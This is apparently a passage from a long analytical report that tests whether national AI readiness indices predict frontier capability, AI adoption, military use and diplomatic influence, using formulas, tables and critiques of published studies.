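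Most plausibly, a large research community helps a country build frontier models but is far from sufficient. It supplies engineers and ideas, but a lab also needs chips and someone willing to pay for them. If so, low research output would predict failure to reach the frontier more reliably than high output would predict success. Testing this would require paper counts from, say, 2018 and model results from 2025 for many countries, with an adjustment for the models each country already had in 2018.

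### How can a test remove the circularity?

The same problem affects any test of the full indices. Stanford's score includes counts of models, so part of any match with frontier capability is built in. The Tortoise index is also circular, because it counts large AI models under both its research and development pillars. Together those pillars had 40% of the weight in 2023, but it is unclear how much of that was for models.

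Taking an indicator out of a weighted average is simple:

*score without the indicator = (original score − points from the indicator) ÷ (1 − weight of the indicator)*

Notable models have a weight of 0.037 in Stanford's index. They added 3.67 points to the American score and about 0.90 to the Chinese score, assuming the country with the fewest had none. Removing them changes the American score from 70.06 to 68.9 and the Chinese score from 40.17 to 40.8, so China's score rises from 57% to 59% of the American score. This indicator therefore adds little circularity, but only because the index gives models so little weight.

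A fair test would remove all the model indicators from the index and then compare three forecasts of later capability: one based on the models that countries had already built, one based on the rest of the index, and one based on both. The index would be useful for forecasting only if the forecast based on both were more accurate than the one based on past models alone.

The share of variation that two predictors explain together is:

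*share explained = (a² + b² − 2 × a × b × c) ÷ (1 − c²)*

Here *a* is the correlation between past models and later capability, *b* is the correlation between the rest of the index and later capability, and *c* is the correlation between the two predictors. Suppose *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.85. The rest of the index would explain 64% of the variation in later capability on its own. Past models alone would explain 81%, and adding the dozens of indicators in the rest of the index would raise that to only 81.4%.

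The measure of later capability should also come from a different source than the score. Stanford takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, so if a test counted later models from the same list, both the score and the outcome would depend on Epoch AI's judgement of what is notable. Benchmark results from an organisation such as CAISI would be more independent.

### Investing for the index

Governments read these rankings, and some want to rise in them. In *Brainstorm AI Singapore 2024*, a Tortoise researcher said policymakers use the index to inform their national AI strategies. Levy Yeyati argues that rankings can lead governments to "invest for the index", spending on what raises their score instead of what their country needs.

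Saudi Arabia is the best-documented example of a government aiming for a rank. Levy Yeyati reports that the country's national strategy for data and AI set a goal of being among the "top 15 countries globally in AI". In 2024, Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th on the Tortoise index. When the ranking came out, Tortoise told Arab News that the Saudi authorities should consider investing in talent and operating environment, two of the pillars it scores.

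This shows that the Saudi government wanted a high rank, but not that it wasted money to get one. Saudi Arabia has other reasons to invest in AI, and Tortoise changed its list of countries that year, so some of the rise may have come from the new method. Levy Yeyati also writes that several Latin American countries published strategies with negligible budgets, often in English, to become more visible in the rankings, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

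Targeting an indicator makes it a worse predictor even if no one cheats. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a country's result on an indicator is the sum of its real capability and other influences unrelated to capability. Then:

*correlation with capability = √(variance of capability ÷ (variance of capability + variance of other influences))*

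Variance measures how much something differs between countries. If capability has a variance of 1 and the other influences on an indicator have a variance of 0.25, the correlation between the indicator and capability is 0.89. If some governments then start working to raise the indicator and others don't, the variance of the other influences might increase to 2. The correlation would fall to 0.58, although no country's capability had changed.

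Yes-or-no indicators also become less informative as more countries meet them. In 2017, having a national strategy set Canada apart. By 2021, according to Campello and colleagues, more than 30 other countries and regions had one. The variance of such an indicator is *p × (1 − p)*, where *p* is the share of countries with a yes. It is 0.25 when half the countries have a strategy and about 0.05 when 95% do, at which point the indicator mostly identifies the few countries without one.

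China shows how strongly incentives outside AI rankings can affect research counts. For years, Chinese local governments subsidised patents and many universities paid researchers bonuses for publishing papers. The central government later moved to end both practices because they encouraged quantity over quality. Some of China's lead in AI patents may therefore reflect the subsidies, though its recent models show that much of its research strength is real.

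Indicators that depend on public evidence have a milder version of the problem. Oxford Insights invites governments to send in evidence for its next edition, which should make the data more complete but also rewards governments that are good at documenting their work. Iida and colleagues think the index probably understates China's position, partly because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. For public sector adoption, China scored 49 and Fiji scored 66.

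Some indicators remain useful even when governments target them. If a government buys a supercomputer only to climb a ranking, its researchers can still train models on it, but a strategy document written for the same reason may change nothing except the country's score.

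## Do the scores predict which countries use AI?

Readiness scores broadly separate countries where many people use AI from countries where few do, but they are much worse at ordering the countries near the top. The clearest example is the United States, which came first on Oxford's 2024 index and third on the IMF's but ranks only 21st for the share of people who use AI. Grouping countries by national income gives much the same broad split, and nobody has properly tested whether the scores add any predictive power beyond income.

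AI use is the fairest test of the readiness indices because it comes closest to what their publishers set out to measure. It also matters to people who argue that a country gains more power by spreading AI through its economy than by inventing it.

### How many people use AI?

The most widely quoted adoption rates come from Microsoft. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, and Singapore followed with 63.4%. The American rate was 31.3%.

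A newer edition with second-quarter figures appeared in September 2026. It covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reports that the UAE reached 73.3% and South Korea rose to 12th. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) puts the United States at 33.0%, still in 21st place.

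These figures are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts with anonymous usage data from devices it can observe, rather than a survey. It then adjusts for the devices and operating systems it can't observe, for the share of people who are online, and for population.

The adjustments can change a country's rank a great deal. Suppose half of a country's Windows users visit an AI tool and 80% of its working-age people are online. If people who only have phones are as likely to use AI as Windows users, the adoption rate is 40%. If phone-only users make up half of those online and are half as likely to use AI, the rate is 30%. In the first-quarter table, a rate of 40% would put the country 11th, and 30% would leave it outside the top 25.

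The rate also doesn't measure how much each person uses AI. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day. Small differences in rank also mean little, since only two percentage points separate 19th place from 25th.

Microsoft's figures probably understate AI use in China, so they are a poor basis for judging China's readiness rank. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) lists the tools that Microsoft counts, which include DeepSeek and the chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba but not Kimi or ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Anyone who uses only Doubao would count as a non-user. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market, which is hard to believe unless the calculation leaves out DeepSeek's largest domestic rivals.

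The UAE's high position looks more secure because a second source supports it. Ata reports in Gulf News that the World Bank ranks the country among the top ten for ChatGPT adoption.

### How do the readiness ranks compare?

The table covers every country in the top ten of either Oxford's 2024 index or the IMF's 2023 index. A dash means the country was outside that index's top ten. Both indexes came out well over a year before the adoption rates, so the table tests whether their scores predicted adoption.

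| Country | Oxford rank, 2024 | IMF rank, 2023 | Adoption rate, first quarter of 2026 | Adoption rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 | 1 | 63.4% | 2 |
| France | 4 | – | 47.8% | 5 |
| New Zealand | – | 8 | 43.0% | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | – | 42.2% | 8 |
| Netherlands | 7 | 4 | 42.1% | 9 |
| Australia | 10 | – | 39.5% | 11 |
| Switzerland | – | 7 | 37.8% | 14 |
| Canada | 6 | – | 37.3% | 15 |
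| South Korea | 3 | – | 37.1% | 16 |
| Sweden | – | 10 | 36.1% | 17 |
| United States | 1 | 3 | 31.3% | 21 |
| Denmark | – | 2 | 31.2% | 22 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 31.1% | 23 |
| Finland | 9 | 6 | Below 30.2% | Below 25th |
| Estonia | – | 5 | Below 30.2% | Below 25th |

The indices did well in one respect, since 13 of these 15 countries are among the top 25 of 147 economies for AI use. We would expect only two or three if the 15 had been picked at random.

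The scores predicted use much less well among the top-ranked countries. Five countries made the top ten of both the Oxford and IMF indices, and three of those five (the United States, Germany and Finland) rank 21st or lower for use. Among Oxford's top ten, the rank correlation between readiness and use is 0.33, or 0.58 without the United States. Among the IMF's top ten, it is about 0.16. Ten similar countries are too few for a precise estimate, but neither ranking is much help in identifying which advanced economy uses AI most.

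The UAE, Norway, Ireland, Spain and Qatar are in Microsoft's top ten for AI use, but none of them was in the top ten of either index. Oxford's top ten contained four of Microsoft's top ten, and the IMF's contained three. A list of the ten richest countries by purchasing power per person would have done at least as well, because it includes Singapore, Norway, Ireland and Qatar, which are all in Microsoft's top ten.

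Some of the broad agreement also arises because both measures partly reflect internet access. Microsoft adjusts its AI use rates for it, and the readiness indices give points for digital infrastructure. A country with poor internet access therefore tends to score low on both, however much its connected citizens use AI.

### Why does the United States use less AI than its scores suggest?

Microsoft concludes that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself produce widespread use. The United States has the leading frontier labs and a lot of computing power, which both raise its readiness scores. But people in other countries can use the same American chatbots, often for free, so building them adds little to a country's own use.

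Microsoft also points to trust, citing a 2025 survey in which about 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Trust may well help explain the UAE's lead, but it can't explain why the United States trails Western Europe, where Microsoft reports that trust is about as low. Norway, Ireland and France all have adoption rates above 47%.

Microsoft also attributes the UAE's high AI use to policy, as the country published an AI strategy and appointed a minister for AI in 2017. If that is right, policy indicators, which are poor predictors of frontier capability, might predict use better. The evidence from other countries is weak, though. Egypt and Serbia have full marks for policy but are outside the top 25 for use, while France ranks fifth despite a much lower policy score.

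South Korea shows how quickly AI use can change for reasons that an index would not capture. It ranked 25th in use in the first half of 2025, far below its third place on Oxford's index, but had risen to 12th a year later. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, and a large improvement in how well OpenAI's models handle Korean. On a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. South Korea's rank in use is now closer to its rank on Oxford's index, partly because OpenAI, an American company, improved its product.

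### Can a country's jobs predict its AI use?

Murugan and colleagues estimated how much of each country's work AI could assist, then checked whether the estimate matched actual AI use.

They started with scores for occupations from the International Labour Organization (ILO). To create those scores, ILO researchers asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on them to score the remaining tasks. Murugan and colleagues then averaged the scores across each country's workforce:

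*national exposure = sum of (share of workers in an occupation × exposure of that occupation)*

For example, if 60% of workers had office jobs with an exposure of 0.40 and the rest had farm jobs with an exposure of 0.15, national exposure would be 0.30. Across 141 countries, exposure ranged from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial sector. The study leaves out China, Canada and Saudi Arabia because the ILO doesn't have detailed enough job data for them.

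Murugan and colleagues compared exposure with three measures of use: Anthropic's count of Claude conversations per working-age person during one week in February 2026, OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person in 2025, and Microsoft's adoption rate for the first quarter of 2026. The table shows the share of the variation between countries that each set of predictors explained.

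| Predictors | Claude use (114 countries) | ChatGPT rank (88) | Microsoft adoption rate (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 77% | 81% | 61% |
| Income per person | 84% | 87% | 60% |
| White-collar share of jobs | 79% | 83% | 65% |
| Income and white-collar share | 86% | 91% | 67% |
| All three | 86% | 91% | 67% |

On its own, exposure predicts AI use well. A country whose exposure is 0.10 higher has an adoption rate about 20 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure, and about 12 times as much Claude use per person. But income alone predicts use better on two of the three measures, and exposure adds almost nothing once the model includes income and the white-collar share. This is because the white-collar share accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure, even though exposure is built from thousands of judgements about tasks.

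The United States and the UAE are outliers in the relationship between exposure and adoption, as they are for the readiness indices. The United States has an exposure of 0.323, almost the same as Belgium and Australia, but its adoption rate is about eight points lower than theirs. The UAE is the larger outlier. Its exposure of 0.281 implies an adoption rate about nine points below the American rate, but its actual rate is 39 points above the American rate.

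Income explains much less of the variation in Microsoft's measure than in the other two. The difference may be partly statistical. The study uses the logarithm of Claude use and only the ranks for ChatGPT, which limits the influence of countries with extreme values, while Microsoft's percentages give the UAE and Singapore their full weight. Microsoft's measure also counts users of many tools, while each of the others counts activity on one company's chatbot.

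Murugan and colleagues' results provide a baseline for judging readiness indexes, although the study did not test one. Income and white-collar share together explain 67% of the variation in Microsoft's rates. To raise that to 70%, a readiness score would have to explain about 9% of the remaining variation, which means a partial correlation of about 0.30.

### Does regulatory readiness add to income?

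The best evidence for a readiness score comes from an IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), which estimated the value of the time that AI saves in each country. The estimate combines the number of conversations about each task, the hours saved per conversation and local wages. Modifying existing software, for instance, takes an estimated 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. The total for 86 countries was $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their GDP, and ranged from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about the size of the AI market.

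Fan and Nguyen then asked which countries get the most value from AI relative to GDP. Income per person, with an adjustment for the date of the data, explained 29% of the variation. Adding six more variables raised this to 44%. One of the six, the IMF index's score for regulation, had a strong positive association with the value of AI use, while income no longer had a clear association of its own. Fan and Nguyen call regulatory readiness the "dominant predictor".

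The study also found that in nearly every country, the time savings from AI go disproportionately to highly paid occupations, but the imbalance is smaller in countries with higher incomes and higher regulatory scores. Neither income nor regulatory score predicted whether the imbalance was shrinking, but having English as an official language did.

These results are more favourable to the IMF index than anything in Murugan and colleagues' study, and the index's data predate the period of use. But they don't show that the full index predicts AI use better than income does. Fan and Nguyen included only the regulatory part, because the other parts were too closely correlated with income to enter separately. They acknowledge that the same problem may explain why income lost its significance. The regulatory score also reflects how effective a government is in general, so the result may be due more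 to good government than to AI rules. The increase from 29% to 44% comes from all six variables together, including the size of the service sector.

The form of Fan and Nguyen's model may also have inflated the apparent effect of the regulatory score. Their income-only model assumes that each doubling of income per person adds the same amount to the value of AI use, about 0.27% of GDP. Their own averages suggest that the increase gets larger as income rises, from 0.1% of GDP in low-income countries to about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 4.2% in high-income countries. Murugan and colleagues' results similarly imply that each doubling of income per person goes with roughly twice as much Claude use per person. Because the regulatory score is highest in rich countries, its estimated effect could include some of the increase that the income-only model misses. Repeating the analysis with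 the logarithm of value would show how much of the regulatory effect remains.

The data cover conversations on Claude's consumer website and exclude businesses that connect to the model directly. They also exclude China, where Anthropic does not operate. Claude itself estimated the hours saved, although the total changed little when Fan and Nguyen used the upper and lower ends of the ranges.

### The test that nobody has run

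Nobody has yet tested whether adding a complete readiness score to a model that already includes income improves its predictions of later AI use. The test would not be difficult, because the IMF's 2023 scores and Microsoft's 2026 adoption rates are both public and overlap for more than 100 countries. A researcher could fit one model with income and white-collar share and another that also includes the readiness score, then compare their errors on countries left out of the fitting. Repeating the comparison with Claude and ChatGPT data would show whether the result depends on Microsoft's adjustment for internet access.

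Adding the score to income and office work would probably improve predictions of AI use a little, because the regulatory part seems to contain some information that income doesn't. A large improvement is unlikely, because income and office work already explain most of the variation and the scores are wrong about the same prominent country as those two predictors. For now, income is the best starting point for guessing how widely a country uses AI, and a high readiness rank is weak additional evidence.

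## Do the scores track what matters for national security and international influence?

The general indices measure very little of what defence and intelligence agencies want from AI. They count models and supercomputers, but don't measure cyber capability, military use, or government access to privately owned models. It is also unclear whether high scores bring international influence. The most direct study found no clear effect, but its main outcome was the quality of digital government, a poor proxy for influence.

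### What do defence and intelligence agencies want from AI?

The US government has described its AI requirements for national security in detail. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, also covers the intelligence agencies. The table compares the main requirements with the closest indicators in the Tortoise, Stanford, Oxford and IMF indices.

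| Capability | What the US government wants | Closest indicator in the general indices |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Quick access to the most advanced models from several suppliers | Number of notable or large models |
| Secure computing power and chips | High-security AI computing centres and a supply chain that survives a conflict | Supercomputers and general digital infrastructure |
| Cyber offence and defence | Protection of American models from theft, and tests of what frontier models can do in cyberspace | None that tests attack or defence |
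| Military integration | AI in planning, intelligence and weapons, with frequent updates | Oxford's public sector adoption pillar, which concerns public services |
| State access to private models | Contracts that stop a company from disabling a system the armed forces rely on | None |

Only the first two capabilities have indicators that match them reasonably well, and even those indicators are crude. A count of notable models doesn't show whether any of them is at the frontier, and a public list of supercomputers doesn't show how much secure computing power an intelligence agency has.

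The tests of cyber capability come from a separate order that Trump signed three days before the memorandum. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models. The memorandum directs agencies to help companies resist "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

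Other governments have different priorities. According to Chatham House, China's approach centres on regime stability, public safety and control over data. Israel invests in military robotics and autonomous warfare. The United Kingdom considers advanced AI essential to its future defence but accepts that it can't realistically build everything at home, so it plans to combine public computing power with private and foreign supplies. Only the United States and China aim to dominate the frontier. Anyone building an index of "AI for security" would therefore have to choose whose aims to measure.

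Cyber capability is the easiest of the missing items to test in public. CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark has 285 difficult exercises in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed program. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, solved 32% of them, the same share estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it scored lower than V4 Pro on all three mathematics benchmarks. A single score for a country's AI would not show this difference. But these exercises only partly resemble real operations, which also depend on secrecy, access to the target and skilled people.

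### Having a capability and using it well

The United States ranked first on the Tortoise, Stanford and Oxford indices in 2024, yet its officials complain that its armed forces have made poor use of AI. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department had historically deployed too little AI. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth says too much military data is "stranded" in separate programs and databases.

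These officials were promoting their own reforms, so they had a reason to criticise what came before. Still, the Department of War now treats the speed of updates and the rate of adoption as "decisive variables". It wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and it plans to give AI tools to all three million civilian and military staff.

A simple formula shows why speed matters. If each country's armed forces use their own country's models, then:

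*military lead = frontier lead + rival's delay in fielding models − own delay in fielding models*

Suppose a country's best models are eight months ahead of its rival's. If its armed forces take 12 months to put a new model into service and the rival's take two, the rival's forces will have models that are two months more advanced (8 + 2 − 12 = −2). If the leading country cuts its delay to one month, its forces will be nine months ahead. Counting models could not distinguish these two cases, because the frontier lead is the same in both.

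A government must also be able to use the models that its country's companies build. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz draw on their experience in government to assess the June memorandum. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes that US security agencies depend on AI infrastructure they do not own. Private companies built both the computing centres and the models.

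Nguyen links the memorandum to a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop those limits. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

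The White House memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. During such a dispute, an index would still count Anthropic's models towards the American total, so the total could overstate how many models the government can use.

### Ukraine, Russia and Israel

Ukraine ranked 40th of 195 countries in Oxford's 2025 index as first published, up 14 places in a year. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation highlights the country's high marks for digital government services and for laws that match international standards, but mentions defence only briefly.

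Some Ukrainian drones use image recognition to keep following a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Ukrainian software also combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared digital map. Most of the 39 countries ranked above Ukraine have never used AI in a major war.

Ukraine's rank in the top 21% of countries is respectable, but it comes from digital public services and good legislation, which don't show how well the country's drones work. This isn't a failure by Oxford Insights, which set out to measure how well governments can use AI to benefit the public.

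*Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, presents an index that is meant to measure power. It ranks 25 countries on AI and four other technologies, with Russia 10th overall and Ukraine 24th. Ukraine nevertheless held most of its territory through 2025, with a great deal of foreign help.

Russia has battlefield AI too. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding a small Nvidia computer in a Russian drone that could recognise targets by itself. Such drones don't need a frontier model or a national supercomputer, so a country far from the frontier can still have dangerous military AI.

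War can also lower a country's score while improving its military technology. Rosenbach and colleagues attribute Ukraine's low rank in space technology to the war, which stopped nearly all of the country's space activity. The war also gave Ukrainian engineers an urgent reason to develop battlefield AI, which earns no points on the index.

Israel came ninth on Tortoise's 2024 index but 18th on the Belfer index, which covers five technologies. Rosenbach and colleagues note that Israel's space programme is mainly military, with 12 military satellites, and that this narrow focus lowers its space ranking. Israel therefore places lower on the Belfer index partly because its space programme concentrates on security.

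Israel's war in Gaza shows that having AI is a poor guide to how a country uses it. In 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, the software worked very fast and the human checks were dangerously weak.

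### The Iran war and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system for finding and selecting targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

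Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

If old intelligence caused the error, a more capable model might not have prevented it. A faster system could even have given staff less time to notice the mistake. The United States has the computing power, models and companies that earn high scores, and those probably helped it strike so many targets so quickly. No index measures whether its target data were current or whether its officers acted on warnings.

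### How much can a few wars prove?

These cases show what the indices leave out, but they can't establish how well the scores predict military success in general. AI is only one of many influences on a war, along with allies, geography, soldiers, ammunition and political aims. Ukraine's survival therefore doesn't prove that its AI is better than Russia's, and American air power over Iran doesn't prove that Stanford's ranking is right.

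There are also too few cases to test whether an index predicts well. Suppose an index picks the more capable of two rivals 70% of the time, which would make it quite useful. It would still get at least one of three independent cases wrong about 66% of the time, while a coin toss would get all three right 12.5% of the time. With 30 independent cases, the index would be right about 21 times on average, and a coin toss would be right at least 21 times only about 2% of the time.

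Real wars provide fewer than 30 independent tests because the cases overlap. Ukraine and Russia are in the same war, and Israel fought in both Gaza and Iran. Analysts also tend to choose surprising cases, which makes any index look worse than it would in a random sample. For a fairer test, analysts would choose the countries and define success before anyone knew the results.

### Does AI readiness bring diplomatic influence?

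Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues tried to test this in their July 2026 study, with the same five measures and roughly 149 countries as in their comparison of the indices.

Readiness only loosely follows economic size or military strength, and it does not translate directly into international power. In Oxford's 2023 index, Singapore scored 82.0, less than three points below the United States, though it has far less international power. China scored about 70.

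The study's main outcome is one of those five measures, the United Nations index of digital government, which combines online services, telecommunications and human capital. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues reason that better digital government could eventually bring more diplomatic influence. That may be true, but a country can have excellent online services and little influence in treaty negotiations.

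Oxford's index and the UN index are strongly associated at a single point in time. A country that scores ten points higher on Oxford's index scores about 0.06 to 0.08 higher on the UN index, where most countries fall between 0.3 and 0.95. The association remains after controlling for income, population and region, but part of it exists only because the two indices overlap.

One of the reported results also seems to be wrong. For a regression with readiness as the only predictor, the study reports a standardised coefficient of about 0.82 and reports that readiness explains about 82% of the variation. With one predictor, the share explained is the square of that coefficient, so 0.82 would imply about 67%.

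Readiness also correlates at about 0.65 with political stability, which overlaps less with the readiness indicators. Countries with high readiness tend to have more diplomatic missions abroad, but the data on missions are limited. Rich countries can usually afford both embassies and good digital infrastructure, so neither result shows that AI readiness produces influence.

To get closer to cause and effect, Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues followed countries from 2019 to 2023 and tested whether a country did better on the outcome the year after its readiness improved. They controlled for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries. The main analysis used about 495 yearly observations from 177 countries. The coefficients were near zero and not statistically significant.

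They also compared countries before and after they adopted their first national AI strategy, for up to three years on each side. The basic calculation is:

*effect = change in countries that adopted a strategy − change in countries that did not*

For example, if adopters rose from 0.60 to 0.66 on the UN index while other countries rose from 0.50 to 0.55, the estimated effect would be 0.01. This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without adoption. The actual estimates were again small and indistinguishable from zero.

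These results are weak evidence in either direction, partly because the UN publishes its index only every two years. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues fill the gaps by repeating the previous year's score, so when they use readiness in 2022 to predict digital government in 2023, they are actually predicting the 2022 score. Each country has only two different UN scores between 2020 and 2023, so the 495 observations contain far less information than 495 independent ones would. The test could easily miss a real but slow effect.

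The study concludes that readiness indicates "latent capacity", meaning the potential for future influence. This fits the results, but so do many other explanations, because a country can have potential for years without any visible effect. The study's advice that governments treat readiness as a foreign-policy priority goes beyond its evidence.

Its best direct evidence about influence is membership of international bodies. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum for cooperation on AI policy, began with 15 members, all with high readiness scores, and Canada, France and Japan hosted its expert centres. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues suggest that such countries can gain influence by supplying experts, exporting their rules and building coalitions. But wealthy democracies founded many of these bodies and largely chose the early members, so membership partly reflects existing alliances. A better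 test would be to count the proposals each country made and how many of them the others adopted.

The study also gives an example of how little a strategy document can reveal. Germany would have received full marks on a yes-or-no indicator for publishing its first national cyber strategy in 2011, even though the strategy defined cyberspace so narrowly that it excluded isolated systems, such as the industrial controls of a nuclear power station.

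### Does an index built for strategic competition do better?

Rosenbach and colleagues designed the Belfer index to help policymakers compare national power in technology. Semiconductors make up 35% of the overall score, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15% and quantum technology 5%. The AI score has eight pillars:

| Pillar | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private AI funding, plus state-guided funds for China |
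| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Number of notable models |
| Computing power | 15% | Number of ranked supercomputers |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband subscriptions |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | How often a country's models beat others on a set of tests |
| Global player | 2.5% | Role in international AI summits and agreements |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | Number of AI laws |

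The index avoids some of the faults of the general indices. Models account for 25% of the AI score, compared with about 7% of Stanford's 2023 score, and a country can gain at most five points from laws and diplomacy. Because every frontier lab needs advanced chips, the index also measures chip design, manufacturing and equipment separately. Unlike Stanford, Rosenbach and colleagues add state-guided funding, worth $2.16 billion in 2023, to China's private investment.

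Funding, publications, internet users and broadband make up 55% of the AI score, so a country can do well on them without having a strong model. A main source of the publication data is the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's technology tracker. According to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), the tracker measures research performance, not a country's overall strength in a technology.

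Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that publications are an imperfect measure of talent and that supercomputer rankings miss much of the computing power used for AI. They cite the United Arab Emirates, where the company G42 controls a lot of computing power that ordinary measures overlook. Their finding that China and Europe have similar computing power relies on the Top500 list, which China had largely stopped reporting to.

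A pillar with a small weight can still contribute a substantial share of a country's score. Rosenbach and colleagues calculate an AI score of 6.10 for an imaginary country, which earns 1.35 of those points, or 22%, from its role in international agreements, although that pillar has a weight of only 2.5%. Joining an agreement is much easier than building a frontier model, so diplomacy can noticeably change the ranking of countries near the bottom.

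The index also estimates missing data from GDP, income per person and population. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but an estimate based on income can't show whether a country's technology is better or worse than is typical for its income.

The index's biggest gap for security is that it has security pillars for biotechnology, space and quantum technology but none for AI. Its AI score doesn't measure cyber operations, military use or a government's access to private models. Although the index has a strategic purpose, it therefore measures AI in much the same way as the general indices.

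The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* ranks France sixth in AI and describes this as consistent with the Stanford and Tortoise rankings. This agreement only weakly confirms those rankings, because the Belfer index takes its counts of notable models and AI laws from Stanford.

The Belfer score was also a poor guide to the distance between countries at the frontier. In June 2025, Rosenbach and colleagues placed the United States well ahead, with China and Europe roughly tied behind it. On the Intelligence Index scores reported in 2026, China's best model was three points behind the best American model and at least 18 points ahead of any European model, if Google DeepMind counts as American. The Belfer score covers more than models, so this doesn't refute it as a whole, but a reader who used it to judge frontier capability would have greatly underestimated China.

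The *Standardized Framework* from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, rates the United States and China from 1 to 5 on five dimensions of each technology and shows the ratings side by side on a chart. This makes it harder for strength in one area to hide weakness in another. But a five-point scale is coarse, and ratings of two countries can't be used to judge the others.

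### Does power come from spreading AI or from leading the frontier?

How to choose a good index depends partly on how technology produces national power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a general-purpose technology first matters less than spreading it through the economy. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, are those that many industries can use.

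Ding argues that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after many industries have adapted it to their work, which can take decades. That adaptation requires many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors. In Ding's account, the country that trains those engineers and connects them with industry then grows faster than its rivals, and its economic strength eventually supports military power.

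The book tests this against three industrial revolutions. Britain gained its early lead by using machinery widely. The United States later overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its factories, even though Germany led in important new industries such as chemicals. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chips, but the United States used computers more widely and kept its economic lead.

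Small differences in growth rates can produce large differences in economic size over such periods. If wider use of AI lets one economy grow by 3% a year while its rival grows by 2%, the first will grow by 34% relative to the second over 30 years. A lead of a few months in model quality would matter little by comparison if the rival could soon build or buy something similar.

Ding's argument seems to favour readiness indices over counts of frontier models, but none of the four general indices measures how thoroughly factories, hospitals and armies have rebuilt their work around AI. Microsoft's adoption rates don't measure this either, so the American rank of 21st is only weak evidence that the United States is falling behind in the way Ding considers important.

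Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample, and AI could differ from earlier technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the opposing case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. A country with a small lead at that point could pull far ahead and turn its advantage into weapons and cyber capabilities before its rivals caught up.

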